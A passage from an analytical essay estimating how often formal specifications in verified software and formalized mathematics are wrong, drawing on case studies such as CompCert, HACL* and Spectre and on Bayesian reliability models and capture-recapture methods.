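The count of two also depends on whether a specification includes assumptions about the system's surroundings. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. Fonseca and colleagues assigned the resulting bugs to the shim layer. All eleven shim-layer bugs involved some mismatch between what the verified code assumed and what the unverified code did. Counting such false assumptions as specification errors could therefore raise the total to as many as 13.

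CompCert is a compiler that translates C programs into processor instructions, with a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves what the program does. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) reviewed the parts that the proof takes on trust, along with past fixes. None of the known problems were in the verified parts, but some were in the specification of the target processors. A compiler has to know which registers (a processor's small stores for intermediate values) an instruction overwrites. For some compound instructions on three types of processor, the specification omitted some of the overwritten registers.

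These errors apparently did no harm, because CompCert kept nothing it needed in those registers. But a developer could have added a common optimization that relies on one of them, proved the new version correct, and released a compiler that produced wrong code. Monniaux and Boulmé give no total number of errors.

Amazon Web Services maintains a library of basic C routines, which it verifies with "unit proofs". A unit proof is a short program that states assumptions about a routine's inputs, calls the routine and checks the result, while a tool examines every possible execution up to a size limit. *Verifying Verified Code* (Priya, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a year spent moving all 169 unit proofs to a different verifier. It lists seven bugs, six in specifications or supporting proof code and one in the library. Several of the six had been there for at least two years.

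One unit proof was supposed to test for multiplication overflow but tested for addition overflow instead. The incorrect test passed because the proof tried only two values for one of the numbers. Another proof used "and" where "or" was needed, which put a check behind a condition that could never hold. AWS's own coverage report showed that the check never ran, but apparently nobody noticed. The researchers found a third error, in the definition of a valid byte buffer, only when they allowed simulated memory requests to fail. After hearing of it, AWS reviewed all its proofs of this type and fixed numerous related problems, so the full number is well above six.

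The cryptographic evidence is more contested. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two related libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the verified specification and proof code. Three of those concerned ML-KEM, a key-agreement method meant to resist quantum computers: a wrong constant, a missing step and a false proof about data encoding. The fourth was a wrong specification of multiplication in ML-DSA, a signature scheme, and it undermined the proofs for a version optimized for Intel processors. The false proof sounds more like an error in the proof than in the specification, so only three of the four may be specification errors.

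In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, a response to the discussion of bugs in verified libraries, libcrux developer Bhargavan (2026) wrote that nobody had so far found a bug in libcrux's verified code. The response appeared a week after the first version of Kobeissi's paper, and Kobeissi's total of thirteen comes from a later revision, so the two accounts need not conflict. Bhargavan also stressed that libcrux is a young, pre-release library whose documentation lists which parts have proofs.

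Bhargavan gives a longer record for HACL*, an older verified library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. In nine years of use, its developers twice found errors in the high-level specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. Bugs in the unverified code around it were more common. HACL* has about 245,000 lines of verified source code, so two errors is a good record. However, people happened to notice these errors, and a systematic search might have found more.

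The most heavily tested example is lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. For a 2026 blog post, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not know the code was verified, then told the agent to look for faults. The agent fuzzed the code, running it on about 105 million automatically generated inputs, and found no memory faults in the verified code. It did find one bug in Lean's runtime and another in lean-zip's archive reader, which had no proofs.

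This is good evidence about memory safety but little evidence about the specification. The round-trip theorem would also hold for two routines that copied their input unchanged, and fuzzing for crashes would not reveal that. Other proofs in the project do cover the compression format. The blog post calls the archive bug a "missing specification", which would make it an error of omission, but anyone who read the list of theorems could have seen the gap.

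### Formal statements

A mathematician who formalizes a theorem, like an engineer who formalizes a requirement, can write a formal statement with the wrong meaning. Mathematicians call such a statement a misformalisation. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote Lean versions of the main theorems of 50 recent papers in a leading journal. They worked by hand for ten months and reviewed every statement in depth. They then audited the statements with two AI models, using one of the models twice.

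The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements, or 22%. For seven others, they found that the published theorem was false as written because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one such as that a set is not empty. These seven correspond to faults in a requirements document that nobody caught during formalization, and counting them raises the rate to 36%. The 50 statements were also mostly the easier ones, since the team rated all 207 papers from the period by how hard their theorems would be to state in Lean and began with the easiest.

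Formal Conjectures is a much larger public repository of mathematical problems stated in Lean. Browning and colleagues report that by October 2026 its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations, against 3,604 statements. The ratio is about 14%, but it isn't an error rate, because one statement can need several fixes and one fix can repair several statements. In *Formal Conjectures*, Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) count 291 corrected misformalisations among 7,559 statements, or under 4%, but those 7,559 include thousands of tests and supporting statements.

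About 87% of the 291 arose in translation from an accurate source. For example, one definition required all the coefficients of a polynomial to be odd. No polynomial could meet this condition, because Lean gives every polynomial infinitely many coefficients, and those beyond its degree are zero, which is even. The rest came from conventions that the source left unstated or from errors in the source.

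A better estimate comes from a fixed set of 100 statements that they checked after release. At least 14 were unfaithful to their sources. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems, no easier than the originals. Four were impossible to prove, and three made a weaker claim than intended. In a safety specification, the weaker claims would be the dangerous ones, like the missing limit in Zhao's sine example. People usually notice an unprovable specification because nobody can finish the proof.

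Older benchmarks for theorem-proving AI models have more errors. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared the formal and plain-language versions of 488 competition problems and found discrepancies in more than half. They corrected over 300 Lean statements. Many of the original statements had made the problem easier, for instance by giving away the answer a contestant would have to find. Only 16 problems were impossible to prove.

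Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on miniF2F and four other Lean benchmarks. The checks look for known traps, such as Lean's conventions that 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers and that 2/0 is 0. They produced 4,833 findings, many of them only warnings. In 398 cases the software also proved the defect, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that the assumptions contradict each other. That is about 4% of roughly 10,000 problems, but those problems come from 13 overlapping versions of the five benchmarks, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn against reading the counts as error rates. Such checks also miss statements that are sound but about the wrong thing.

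CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming tasks, is the closest of these collections to verified software. Each task has a specification that a person wrote in Lean. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three AI systems write their own specifications and compare them with the originals. The researchers concluded that 80 of the 161 originals were wrong, and CLEVER's creators reviewed the list and accepted all 80. In 48 cases the cause was a pitfall of the language, such as writing "P and Q" where the writer meant "if P then Q". In 21, the writer had misread the task.

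Sosso and colleagues also show that a successful proof is weak evidence that its specification is right. One of their systems wrote programs and proved them correct against 104 of the original specifications, but 34 of those specifications, about a third, did not describe the task properly.

### Why the rates do not combine

These rates run from under 4% to over 60%, and much of the spread comes from how people counted. AWS's six errors are 3.6% of its unit proofs, but if we count by library, the only library studied had errors. The 3.6% is also misleading because several proofs used the same faulty definition of a byte buffer.

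The error rate also depends on when errors are counted. The 22% in the *Annals* dataset is the rate after human review and before the AI audit. The team fixed everything the models found, and nobody had reported another error by October. Most users of a verified system would want the rate after such fixes, but researchers rarely publish error counts from both before and after the same review.

The miniF2F error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. It is 3% if that means "impossible to prove" and over 60% if it means "needed correction".

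A more thorough search finds more errors in the same material. Researchers who tested CLEVER's specifications on automatically generated examples flagged 18, and a later audit by Sosso and colleagues found 80. The result also depends on who judges. An AI model rated 97% of one system's translations of miniF2F problems as correct, but when Ospanov and colleagues had people check them, the figure fell to 66%. The two HACL* errors came up during ordinary development and use, so they are not comparable with the results of any of these searches.

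Finally, researchers tend to study collections they already suspect contain errors. Sosso and colleagues audited CLEVER after AI systems kept pointing out errors in it during a preliminary experiment, and Ospanov and colleagues knew of earlier complaints about miniF2F. This pushes the published error rates above the average for all formal specifications. Every count also leaves out the errors that nobody found, which pushes the rates down.

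### One library in several classes

Suppose a company releases a new cryptographic library with 10,000 lines of verified code. It implements ten algorithms, each with its own formal specification. A regulator wants to know the probability that at least one of the ten specifications contained an error on the day of release.

She could compare it with other verified systems. Of the eight described above, IronFleet, Chapar, CompCert, the AWS library, HACL* and libcrux each had at least one known specification error, while Verdi and lean-zip had none. She could also use only the two cryptographic libraries, or scale the HACL* record by the number of lines. If she uses a rate p per statement and treats the ten specifications as independent, the probability of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

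| Reference class | Known errors | Estimate for the new library |
|---|---|---|
| Verified systems | 6 of 8 systems | 75% |
| Verified cryptographic libraries | 2 of 2 libraries | 100% |
| HACL*, by size | 2 in 245,000 lines | 8% |
| AWS unit proofs | 6 in 169 proofs | 30% |
| *Annals* theorems before the AI audit | 11 of 50 statements | 92% |
| Formal Conjectures, all errors | 14 of 100 statements | 78% |
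| Formal Conjectures, weakened claims only | 3 of 100 statements | 26% |
| CLEVER | 80 of 161 specifications | 99.9% |

The estimates range from 8% to 100%, even though there is some reason to use each reference class. Some are too high because they assume that errors are independent. If one team writes all ten specifications and tends to repeat its mistakes, errors will cluster in some libraries. With an error rate of 22% per statement, the probability of at least one error could be anywhere from 22%, if the ten specifications are either all right or all wrong, to 92%, if errors are independent.

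Knowing what causes specification errors narrows the range somewhat. A cryptographic specification usually follows a published standard, which is more exact than the one-paragraph task descriptions in CLEVER. Standards also come with test vectors, which are inputs with known correct outputs, so some formalization errors should show up quickly. HACL* is therefore a good match, unlike CLEVER. But the HACL* figure covers only errors that people noticed, and it depends on the assumption that errors grow in proportion to code size. The only young library in the record, libcrux, had errors inside its verified part. For a new library, an estimate of 20% or 30% seems easier to defend than 8%.

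### Can 10⁻⁴ be right?

The rate for the *Annals* theorems is 2,200 times Rushby's 10⁻⁴ for wrong formalization. Even the rate of weakened claims in Formal Conjectures is 300 times Rushby's figure. There are three good defenses of that figure, though none is complete.

The safety functions Rushby had in mind are small. A routine that shuts down a reactor when the temperature passes a limit needs a much shorter specification than a cryptographic library. At the HACL* rate, a function of 100 lines would have an error probability of about 8 × 10⁻⁴, which is not far from his figure. Short specifications are easier to check, but they still need careful checking, since CLEVER's specifications each describe a single small function and half of them were wrong.

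The defender's next point is that Rushby's figure applies only to specifications that people have deliberately tried to break, while the 22% for the *Annals* theorems describes statements that people had mainly read. The AI audit was closer to what Rushby asked for, since its instructions suggested testing special cases and trying to disprove the theorem. Fonseca and colleagues similarly recommend putting bugs into a program on purpose to see whether the verifier still accepts it. This would have exposed the gap in IronFleet's specification.

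So the relevant rate is the one after the challenge, and for the *Annals* theorems it is so far zero in 50. But a true rate of nearly 6% would still produce 50 clean statements one time in twenty, so this hardly supports a rate as low as 10⁻⁴. In Formal Conjectures, at least 14 of the 100 statements were unfaithful, even though more than a third of the repository's statements are tests or basic facts that help check the definitions, and its maintainers regularly have AI provers try to prove and disprove the rest. A team working on a single reactor function would presumably take more care than contributors to a repository of thousands of problems, but nobody has measured how much difference that makes.

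The defender can also point out that most of the known errors in verified software did no damage. The two in distributed systems, at least three in CompCert and six at AWS are not known to have made the delivered software fail. Only the two in HACL*, out of 13, clearly required changes to the code. A critic would add the four in libcrux, which Kobeissi classes as vulnerabilities, and get 6 out of 17.

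This discount is valid if the question is whether the program will ever fail, since a correct program with a faulty specification is still perfect in Littlewood's sense. But in those cases the software worked because the programmers had been careful or lucky, and the proof would not have caught a mistake if they had made one. That protection can also disappear when someone changes the code, as with the CompCert optimization. The discount reduces the lowest estimate for the cryptographic library from 8% to about 1.2%, which is still more than 100 times Rushby's figure.

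Applying the discount to the 100-line function gives about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, almost exactly what Rushby proposed. A defender of that figure has to assume that people noticed every specification error in HACL*, that errors grow in proportion to code, and that most are harmless, although both HACL* errors led to changes in the code. This reading of the record is possible but very favourable. The 10⁻² that Littlewood and Rushby used in their worked example fits the evidence much more easily, at least for small functions.

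All of this concerns formalization errors, since Rushby left requirements errors out of his 10⁻⁴. The record of verified software doesn't separate the two kinds cleanly, and most of these studies compared formal texts with what their authors meant, so a hazard that nobody thought of would not appear in them. None of the studies could have confirmed a rate as low as 10⁻⁴ either. An assessor would need a record of about 30,000 similar specifications, all thoroughly challenged and with no errors found, to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

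## How much can the record of similar systems say about a new one?

The figure of 30,000 specifications assumes that every specification in a class has the same unknown probability p of containing an error, and that errors occur independently. The chance that n specifications are all sound is then (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were any higher, a record of n specifications without an error would be less than 5% likely. Setting 3/n equal to 10⁻⁴ gives n = 30,000.

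People who monitor drug safety use the "rule of three". If none of n trial patients had a certain side effect, they take 3/n as the upper limit of its risk, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule only for samples above 30. In the regulator's invented record, three cryptographic systems had a review and no errors. For them, the rule gives a useless upper limit of 100%, and the exact formula gives 63%.

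Pierre-Simon Laplace's 18th-century "rule of succession" gives a best estimate of p instead of an upper limit. Laplace assumed that, before any data, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After n sound specifications, the weight on each value is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the weighted average of p is 1/(n + 2). For the 50 *Annals* theorems, with no known errors since the AI audit, the best estimate is 1.9%. An estimate of 10⁻⁴ would require 9,998 sound specifications.

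Laplace's assumption implies a 50% chance of an error before any data, which seems too pessimistic for a careful team. An assessor who initially expects an error rate of 1% could instead use 1/(n + 100) after n clean specifications, and 50 of them would lower her estimate to 0.67%. If she starts at 10⁻⁴ and uses 1/(n + 10,000), the same 50 specifications lower it only to 0.995 × 10⁻⁴, so her estimate depends almost entirely on where she started.

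The arithmetic also assumes that somebody checked the n specifications well enough to know they were sound. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who see a report of no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. And the rules treat the old systems and the new one as exchangeable, meaning that their order and labels don't affect the assessor's probabilities. Software reliability researchers have built models that handle both assumptions more explicitly.

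### Products in a family

In *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, Littlewood and Wright (1995) set out to calculate how much the good record of earlier products can increase an assessor's confidence in a new one. At the lower of their model's two levels, a product fails on each demand with a fixed probability p, independently of other demands, so it survives n demands with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

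The upper level describes a family of products, such as those that one team developed by one method for similar uses. Each product has its own value of p, drawn at random from a distribution that the whole family shares. This distribution is bunched close to zero if the team is good and consistent, and wide if the team is erratic. Nobody knows which distribution a real family has, so the assessor must also assign probabilities to the possible distributions.

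The older products' records affect only her beliefs about the family. If those products ran without failure, she gives more weight to families with low failure probabilities and so expects the new product to have a lower p. Failure-free operation of the new product is more direct evidence, because it bears on that product's own p.

Littlewood and Wright call two products similar if an assessor, before seeing either in operation, would have no preference when asked which will turn out more reliable. Two products can be similar in this sense even if she is sure that they are not equally reliable.

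In their numerical example, three earlier products have each handled 10⁷ demands without a failure. The family's distribution is a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, a and b. When a is small, most products have failure probabilities very close to zero. In one version of the example, every a between 0 and 1 and every b between 1 and 2 is equally likely. The results are as follows:

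| Evidence | Chance that the new product survives the next 10⁷ demands |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Three clean predecessors | 75% |
| Its own clean run of 10⁷ demands | 96% |
| Both | 99% |

Littlewood and Wright conclude that excellent predecessors raise confidence in a new product "only modestly". Confidence rises from 6% to 75% after 30 million clean demands on the earlier products, which still leaves a one-in-four chance of failure. Once the new product has its own clean run, the predecessors' record reduces the chance of a failure from about 4% to 1%, a useful gain, especially as it costs the developer almost nothing.

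The 75% comes from a rough calculation. In this example, a product from a family with parameter a survives N demands with a probability of about N^(−a). The average over all a between 0 and 1 is about 1/ln N, or 6.2% when N is 10⁷. Three products from the same family all survive with a probability of about N^(−3a), which averages 1/(3 ln N). For four products, the average is 1/(4 ln N). The chance that a fourth product survives, given that three did, is the four-product average divided by the three-product average, which is 3/4 whatever N is.

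Littlewood and Wright had conjectured a limit of this kind, in which m failure-free predecessors give a probability of m/(m + 1). The number of products therefore matters far more than how long they ran. If the three predecessors had each survived a billion demands instead of ten million, the 75% would rise only to about 79%. Nine predecessors with ten million demands each would raise it to 90%. A probability of 99.99% would require 9,999 predecessors, about as many as Laplace's rule requires.

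Other starting beliefs give higher figures, but only because the figures were high before any records were considered. If the assessor is sure in advance that the family's average failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵, her estimate of the new product's chance of surviving is 96.9% before she looks at any records. The records of the three predecessors raise it to 97.0%.

A run counts as failure-free only if somebody would have noticed a failure. Testers who judge a program's output by its formal specification will not notice when the specification itself is wrong.

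### Learning that a process makes perfect products

A beta distribution gives no probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, so the example above cannot support a claim that a product is perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, add this possibility. In their simplest model, a development process produces a perfect product with probability θ, and every imperfect product fails on each demand with the same probability π. A product can survive n demands because it is perfect or because it is lucky. The probability that k products all survive is

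[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − π)ⁿ]ᵏ.

The assessor must start with some beliefs about θ. Few experts could supply a whole distribution, so Zhao and colleagues ask for one or two points on it, then use whichever distribution through those points gives the most cautious answer. One point is not enough. If she says only that she is 95% confident that θ is at least 0.9, the most cautious distribution puts all its weight right around 0.9, and no record can then change her confidence.

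In their example she gives two points, a 5% probability that θ is below 0.9 and a 10% probability that it is below 0.99. Ten earlier products have each survived 10,000 demands, and an imperfect product would fail about once in a thousand, so luck is practically ruled out. A process with θ at 0.9 produces ten survivors with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. With θ at 0.99, the probability is 90%. The most cautious distribution puts 10% of the weight at about 0.9, half of it just below, and the other 90% at 0.99. By Bayes' theorem, the doubt that θ is at least 0.9 becomes

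(0.05 × 0.35) / (0.10 × 0.35 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 2.1%.

The outcome depends on the number of products, how long they ran and how often an imperfect one would fail:

| Earlier products | Demands on each | Failure probability if imperfect | Doubt, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.0% |
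| 50 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

The fourth row shows why failure-free running doesn't prove a predecessor was perfect. A product that fails once in a million demands has a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 of them, so its record will nearly always look the same as a perfect product's. Specification errors often cause failures this rare, because they matter only in circumstances nobody considered. The Wi-Fi handshake had a security proof from 2005, and an assessor compiling a record in 2016 would have counted it as a success.

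Imperfect products fail at different rates, so Zhao and colleagues also give a more general model. Let θ be the probability that the process produces a perfect product, and R the probability that it produces an imperfect one that survives its n demands. The probability that k products all have clean records is then (θ + R)ᵏ. This depends only on the sum of θ and R, so clean records alone cannot show whether the products are perfect or just haven't failed yet. The assessor has to base a belief about R on something other than these records.

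If she has too few beliefs about R, a clean record can make her more doubtful. In one example, ten clean products raise her doubt from 5% to 5.7%. This happens because the most cautious distribution includes a process in which slightly fewer than 90% of products are perfect, but the rest are all reliable enough to survive. Such a process never has a visible failure, so it fits a clean record better than the alternatives do.

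A low enough ceiling on R removes this effect. The assessor then has to supply seven numbers in all, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that a regulator and a company could negotiate over them. In their illustration, the company starts with a 5% doubt that θ is at least 0.9, and the regulator starts with 10%. If the company sets the ceiling on R at 0.95% and the regulator sets it at 0.98%, fifty clean products reduce their doubts to 0.05% and 0.12%. If the ceilings are instead 0.91% and 9.8%, the same fifty products leave the company with a doubt of 0.05% and the regulator with 11%. Nearly all of this disagreement comes from their different ceilings on R, which neither can observe.

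Even the favourable results support only the weak claim that at least nine in ten of the products are perfect. Claiming that the probability of an imperfect product is 10⁻⁴ would require distinguishing a process with θ at 0.9999 from one with θ at 0.999. The better process would produce fifty perfect products out of fifty 99.5% of the time, and the worse one 95% of the time, so such a record would hardly help to distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues also doubt that anyone will have fifty suitable predecessors. With five, the calculation that gave 2.1% for ten products gives 3.2%.

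### When the new system is better than the old one

Often a new system has just one predecessor, and its developers have good reason to think the new system is better. An assessor might then start with the distribution for the old system's failure probability, based on years of use, and update it on the new system's tests. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, show that this can give an optimistic result even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one.

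In an invented example, the old system is equally likely to be perfect or to fail on one demand in ten. The new system is perfect if the old one was; otherwise, the developers' improvements have reduced the failure rate to one in a thousand. The new system is therefore never worse than the old one. The new system now passes 100 tests.

An assessor who uses the old distribution reasons that a system with a 10% failure rate would almost never pass 100 tests. When the new system passes, she becomes nearly certain that it is perfect and expects a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁶. But the improvements made any remaining fault much harder to detect, so an imperfect new system would pass all 100 tests 90% of the time. The correct probability that it is imperfect is still 47.5%, and the expected failure probability is 4.75 × 10⁻⁴, about 180 times her figure.

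The effect is smaller in Littlewood and colleagues' examples. In one, the old system's failure probability averages about 0.001, and the new system is certainly no worse. After 100,000 clean tests, the shortcut gives an expected failure probability of about 9 × 10⁻⁶, and the most cautious distribution gives 2.6 × 10⁻⁵.

Reviewers and users tend to find the conspicuous errors in a specification first, so the errors that remain after a revision are mostly ones that seldom show. The revised version deserves more trust than the original did before testing, but a clean test of it may well be weaker evidence of correctness than a clean test of the original would have been.

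Certainty that the new system is no worse is also hard to justify, and Littlewood and colleagues mention specification errors as one reason. A new component can meet its own specification more reliably than the old one did and still make the whole system less reliable, if that specification misdescribes what the system needs from the component. The same can happen when the component stays the same but its surroundings change. Engineers reused Ariane 4's inertial platform in Ariane 5 because they wrongly believed that the new rocket would be no more demanding.

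Any remaining doubt can limit how far passing tests lowers the estimated failure rate. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails less than once in a thousand demands, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. Her most cautious estimate of the new system's failure rate never falls below one in a thousand, however many tests it passes. She can avoid this limit if she also gives the old system some chance of being perfect.

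Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider a company that has driven its autonomous cars in one city and wants to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers in a second city where conditions are probably no harder. They found that more accident-free miles in the first city at first reduce the number of miles the company needs in the second, but after a certain point the required number rises again without limit.

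The company's stated beliefs allow the second city to be dangerous in exactly those cases where the first is extremely safe. As the first city's clean record grows very long, it becomes nearly certain that the first city is extremely safe, and the most cautious distribution consistent with those beliefs puts more and more weight on danger in the second. Hardly anyone believes in such a connection. But "95% confident that it is no worse" doesn't specify which cases make up the other 5%, so the assessor needs evidence before she can rule the bad case out.

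### One discovery, many systems

These calculations are cautious only if the assumptions of their statistical models hold. Salako and Muhammad (2025) warn in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that even small departures from independence between demands can change the results significantly. The models of Littlewood and Wright and of Zhao and colleagues also assume that products are independent, so once the family's distribution is fixed, an error in one product is no evidence of an error in another. The discovery of Spectre, a group of attacks on modern processors, shows how badly this assumption can fail.

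In speculative execution, a processor saves time by predicting which way a program will branch and computing ahead along that path. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results but leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. *SoK* (2021), a survey of software defences against Spectre, describes a typical attack. A program checks that a number i is within the bounds of a list before it reads item i. The attacker gets the processor to predict that the check will pass, then supplies an i that points outside the list, at a secret. The processor reads the secret and uses it to choose another memory location to load. It then discards this work, but the loaded data stay in the cache, and the attacker can work out the secret by timing later memory accesses.

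According to *Spectre Attacks* (2018), the assumption that failed was that a processor faithfully executes software, including its safety checks. A great many systems relied on this assumption. Mcilroy, Sevcik and Tebbi (2019) concluded in *Spectre is here to stay* that, on existing hardware, the attacks defeat every confidentiality guarantee that a programming language enforces by itself. Google, where they worked, moved Chrome to a security model that isolates untrusted code in its own processes.

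Whether the attacks exposed specification errors depends on what each proof had excluded. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues had proved in 2013 that seL4, a small operating system kernel, stops information from passing between programs that should be isolated from each other. They assumed correct hardware and excluded timing leaks, which they argued nobody could fully prevent on ordinary hardware. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumption that the hardware model includes every relevant channel for information, and adds, "We know this not to be the case." The general hazard was therefore on record, although the particular attack was new. A customer who needed protection against timing attacks could have learned from the documentation that the proof didn't provide it.

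Cryptographic libraries are a more serious case, because their proofs did concern timing. A program can leak a key if it takes a longer path whenever a bit of the key is 1. In "constant-time" code, secrets never determine which branch the program takes or which memory addresses it accesses, and tools can verify this property. But the definition was based on a processor that executes instructions strictly in order. As *(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style* (2025) explains, attacks through speculative execution fell outside that threat model.

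Cauligi and Disselkoen (2019), in *Constant-Time Foundations for the New Spectre Era*, judged that Spectre attacks had made the old constant-time property "far less useful". They extended the definition to cover speculative execution, and their analysis tool found violations of the new definition in real cryptographic libraries. The old proofs were still valid for the old definition. But people had wanted code that doesn't leak secrets through timing, and the old definition left out one way in which it can. Every library verified against that definition therefore had the same requirements error.

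Suppose that in December 2017 a regulator had a list of 40 libraries with constant-time proofs and no known error in that property. Laplace's rule would have given her an error probability of 1/42, or 2.4%, for the next library. In January 2018 she would have learned that all 40 had the same gap and that the next would too. Because the 40 libraries relied on the same assumption, they counted as only one observation of whether it held.

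She could allow for this by adding a probability q that some assumption behind all the specifications is false. If p is the probability that the new specification has an error of its own, then

P(specification error) = q + (1 − q) × p.

Here q has the same role as the C that Littlewood and Rushby reserved for faults common to two channels. Adding clean systems to the record reduces p but does little to reduce q, because a false assumption that nobody has noticed leaves every record clean. If q is 1%, even 30,000 clean systems leave the total slightly above 1%.

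Research that found no flaw lowers q if it would probably have exposed a false assumption. If the regulator thinks researchers had an even chance of finding one by now and they found none, q falls from 1% to about 0.5%. The number of systems that depend on the assumption, whether 40 or 40,000, makes little difference, except that more people may look for flaws in a widely used one.

Dependence between systems also affects repairs. Several implementations of post-quantum cryptography have adopted the stronger property, "speculative constant-time", and their proofs now share a newer model of the processor. For seL4, researchers are working on "time protection", which aims to close timing channels between programs. In September, Sison (2026) reported on the state of its verification in *Where are we with Time Protection?* Each of these improvements removes a known gap from many systems at once,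 but a mistake in the new model would also affect all of them.

Spectre threatens the secrecy of data but not their integrity, so the proofs in the record that one program cannot alter another's data kept their full value. A regulator who wants to allow for dependence therefore has to check which assumptions each proved property needs, as well as which systems run on the same processors.

### Who belongs to the family?

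Both the models and the rules for choosing a reference class leave this question to the assessor's judgment. Zhao and colleagues find a family most convincing when one company has built a line of products with the same methods and team, under similar budgets and deadlines, because the differences between products are then plausibly accidental. They are more sceptical of a broad family, such as all products of a certain size that follow a certain standard. A little more investigation would probably reveal systematic differences, for example that some producers have much better records than others or that some applications are harder.

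With a broad family, the assessor also may not trust every company's failure reports, and she may have heard only about products that did well. But narrow families contain few products, and the number of products matters most in both models. For a company with five clean predecessors, the calculation based on Littlewood and Wright's example gives a probability of about 5/6.

Their definition of similarity doesn't settle which systems belong in the reference class, because an assessor can be indifferent between two systems simply because she knows little about them. If she knows only that two products are verified, she has no reason to prefer either, so they count as similar. If she then learns that one team had never worked in the field before, the products stop being similar, although neither has changed. The definition works best for an assessor who has looked hard for differences and found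 none that matter.

Grouping systems into families by development process also misses shared assumptions like the one Spectre exposed. The affected libraries came from different teams using different tools, so an assessor could reasonably have put them in several families. For errors in a shared assumption, the relevant group is every system that relies on that assumption.

Zhao and colleagues suggest getting a larger sample by counting the places where a single product runs instead of counting products. A safety component may be in use at hundreds of industrial plants, each with its own pattern of demands, and the same mathematics applies if a new plant is similar to the others. This could reveal a requirement that suits some plants and not others. It is much less likely to reveal a reversed sign or a missing clause that causes trouble only in rare conditions, because every plant has the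 same formal specification and those conditions may not yet have occurred at any of them.

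## Can the errors already found reveal how many remain?

Every estimate so far uses an error rate from other systems, and someone has to choose those systems. Two statistical methods instead use the errors or incidents already found in the specification or system being assessed. Capture-recapture compares the results of two searches for errors. Good-Turing estimation uses the number of kinds of error or incident seen only once.

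### Two searches of the same specifications

The method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake can also estimate the total number of errors from two reviewers' lists. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. Likewise, if one reviewer finds n₁ errors, the other finds n₂ and m errors are on both lists, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m.

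Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*, provide the data for such a comparison. They had language models turn 3,037 programming exercises from the website LeetCode into Lean specifications. Each specification describes the correct outputs twice, once as a mathematical condition and once in a form that a computer can run on test cases. AI agents then tried to prove that the two versions always agree. One of the authors also compared 300 of the specifications with the original exercises, without consulting any model. The two searches found 14 specification errors among the 300:

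| | Exposed by proof attempts | Missed by proof attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the reviewer | 3 | 9 |
| Missed by the reviewer | 2 | ? |

The reviewer found three of the five errors that the proof attempts exposed. If the reviewer catches three-fifths of all errors, the 12 in the top row imply a total of 12 × 5 / 3 = 20, so six remain unseen. With numbers this small the simple formula is unreliable, and it fails completely when the lists have nothing in common. A correction by Chapman adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

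(13 × 6) / 4 − 1 = 18.5

That leaves four or five unseen errors.

Wang and colleagues give an overall error rate of 22 problems in 300, or 7.3%. That count includes ten faulty programs and apparently leaves out the two specification errors that only the proof attempts exposed. The 14 known specification errors give a specification error rate of 4.7%, which the estimated totals would raise to between 6% and 7%.

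But the two searches could not find all the same errors. If a model misunderstood an exercise, both versions of its specification could be wrong in the same way, and the agents could still prove them equivalent. This happened with the nine errors in the top right of the table, which the reviewer noticed after the agents had proved the versions equivalent. After the repairs, the agents proved that the two versions agreed for all 300 specifications, so any remaining error must also be shared by both versions. The estimate of six therefore assumes that the reviewer catches shared errors at the same rate as errors that make the versions disagree.

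There is some reason to doubt that. The two errors the reviewer missed were technical. One condition was supposed to mean "for every i below n, A holds exactly when B does", but Lean grouped the symbols differently, so the specification rejected every output. In the other case, the runnable version used floating-point numbers, about which Lean can prove very little. Someone who reads for meaning may be better at catching misunderstandings than slips like these, in which case fewer than six would remain unseen. The reviewer could also do worse if an ambiguous exercise misled both the reviewer and the model.

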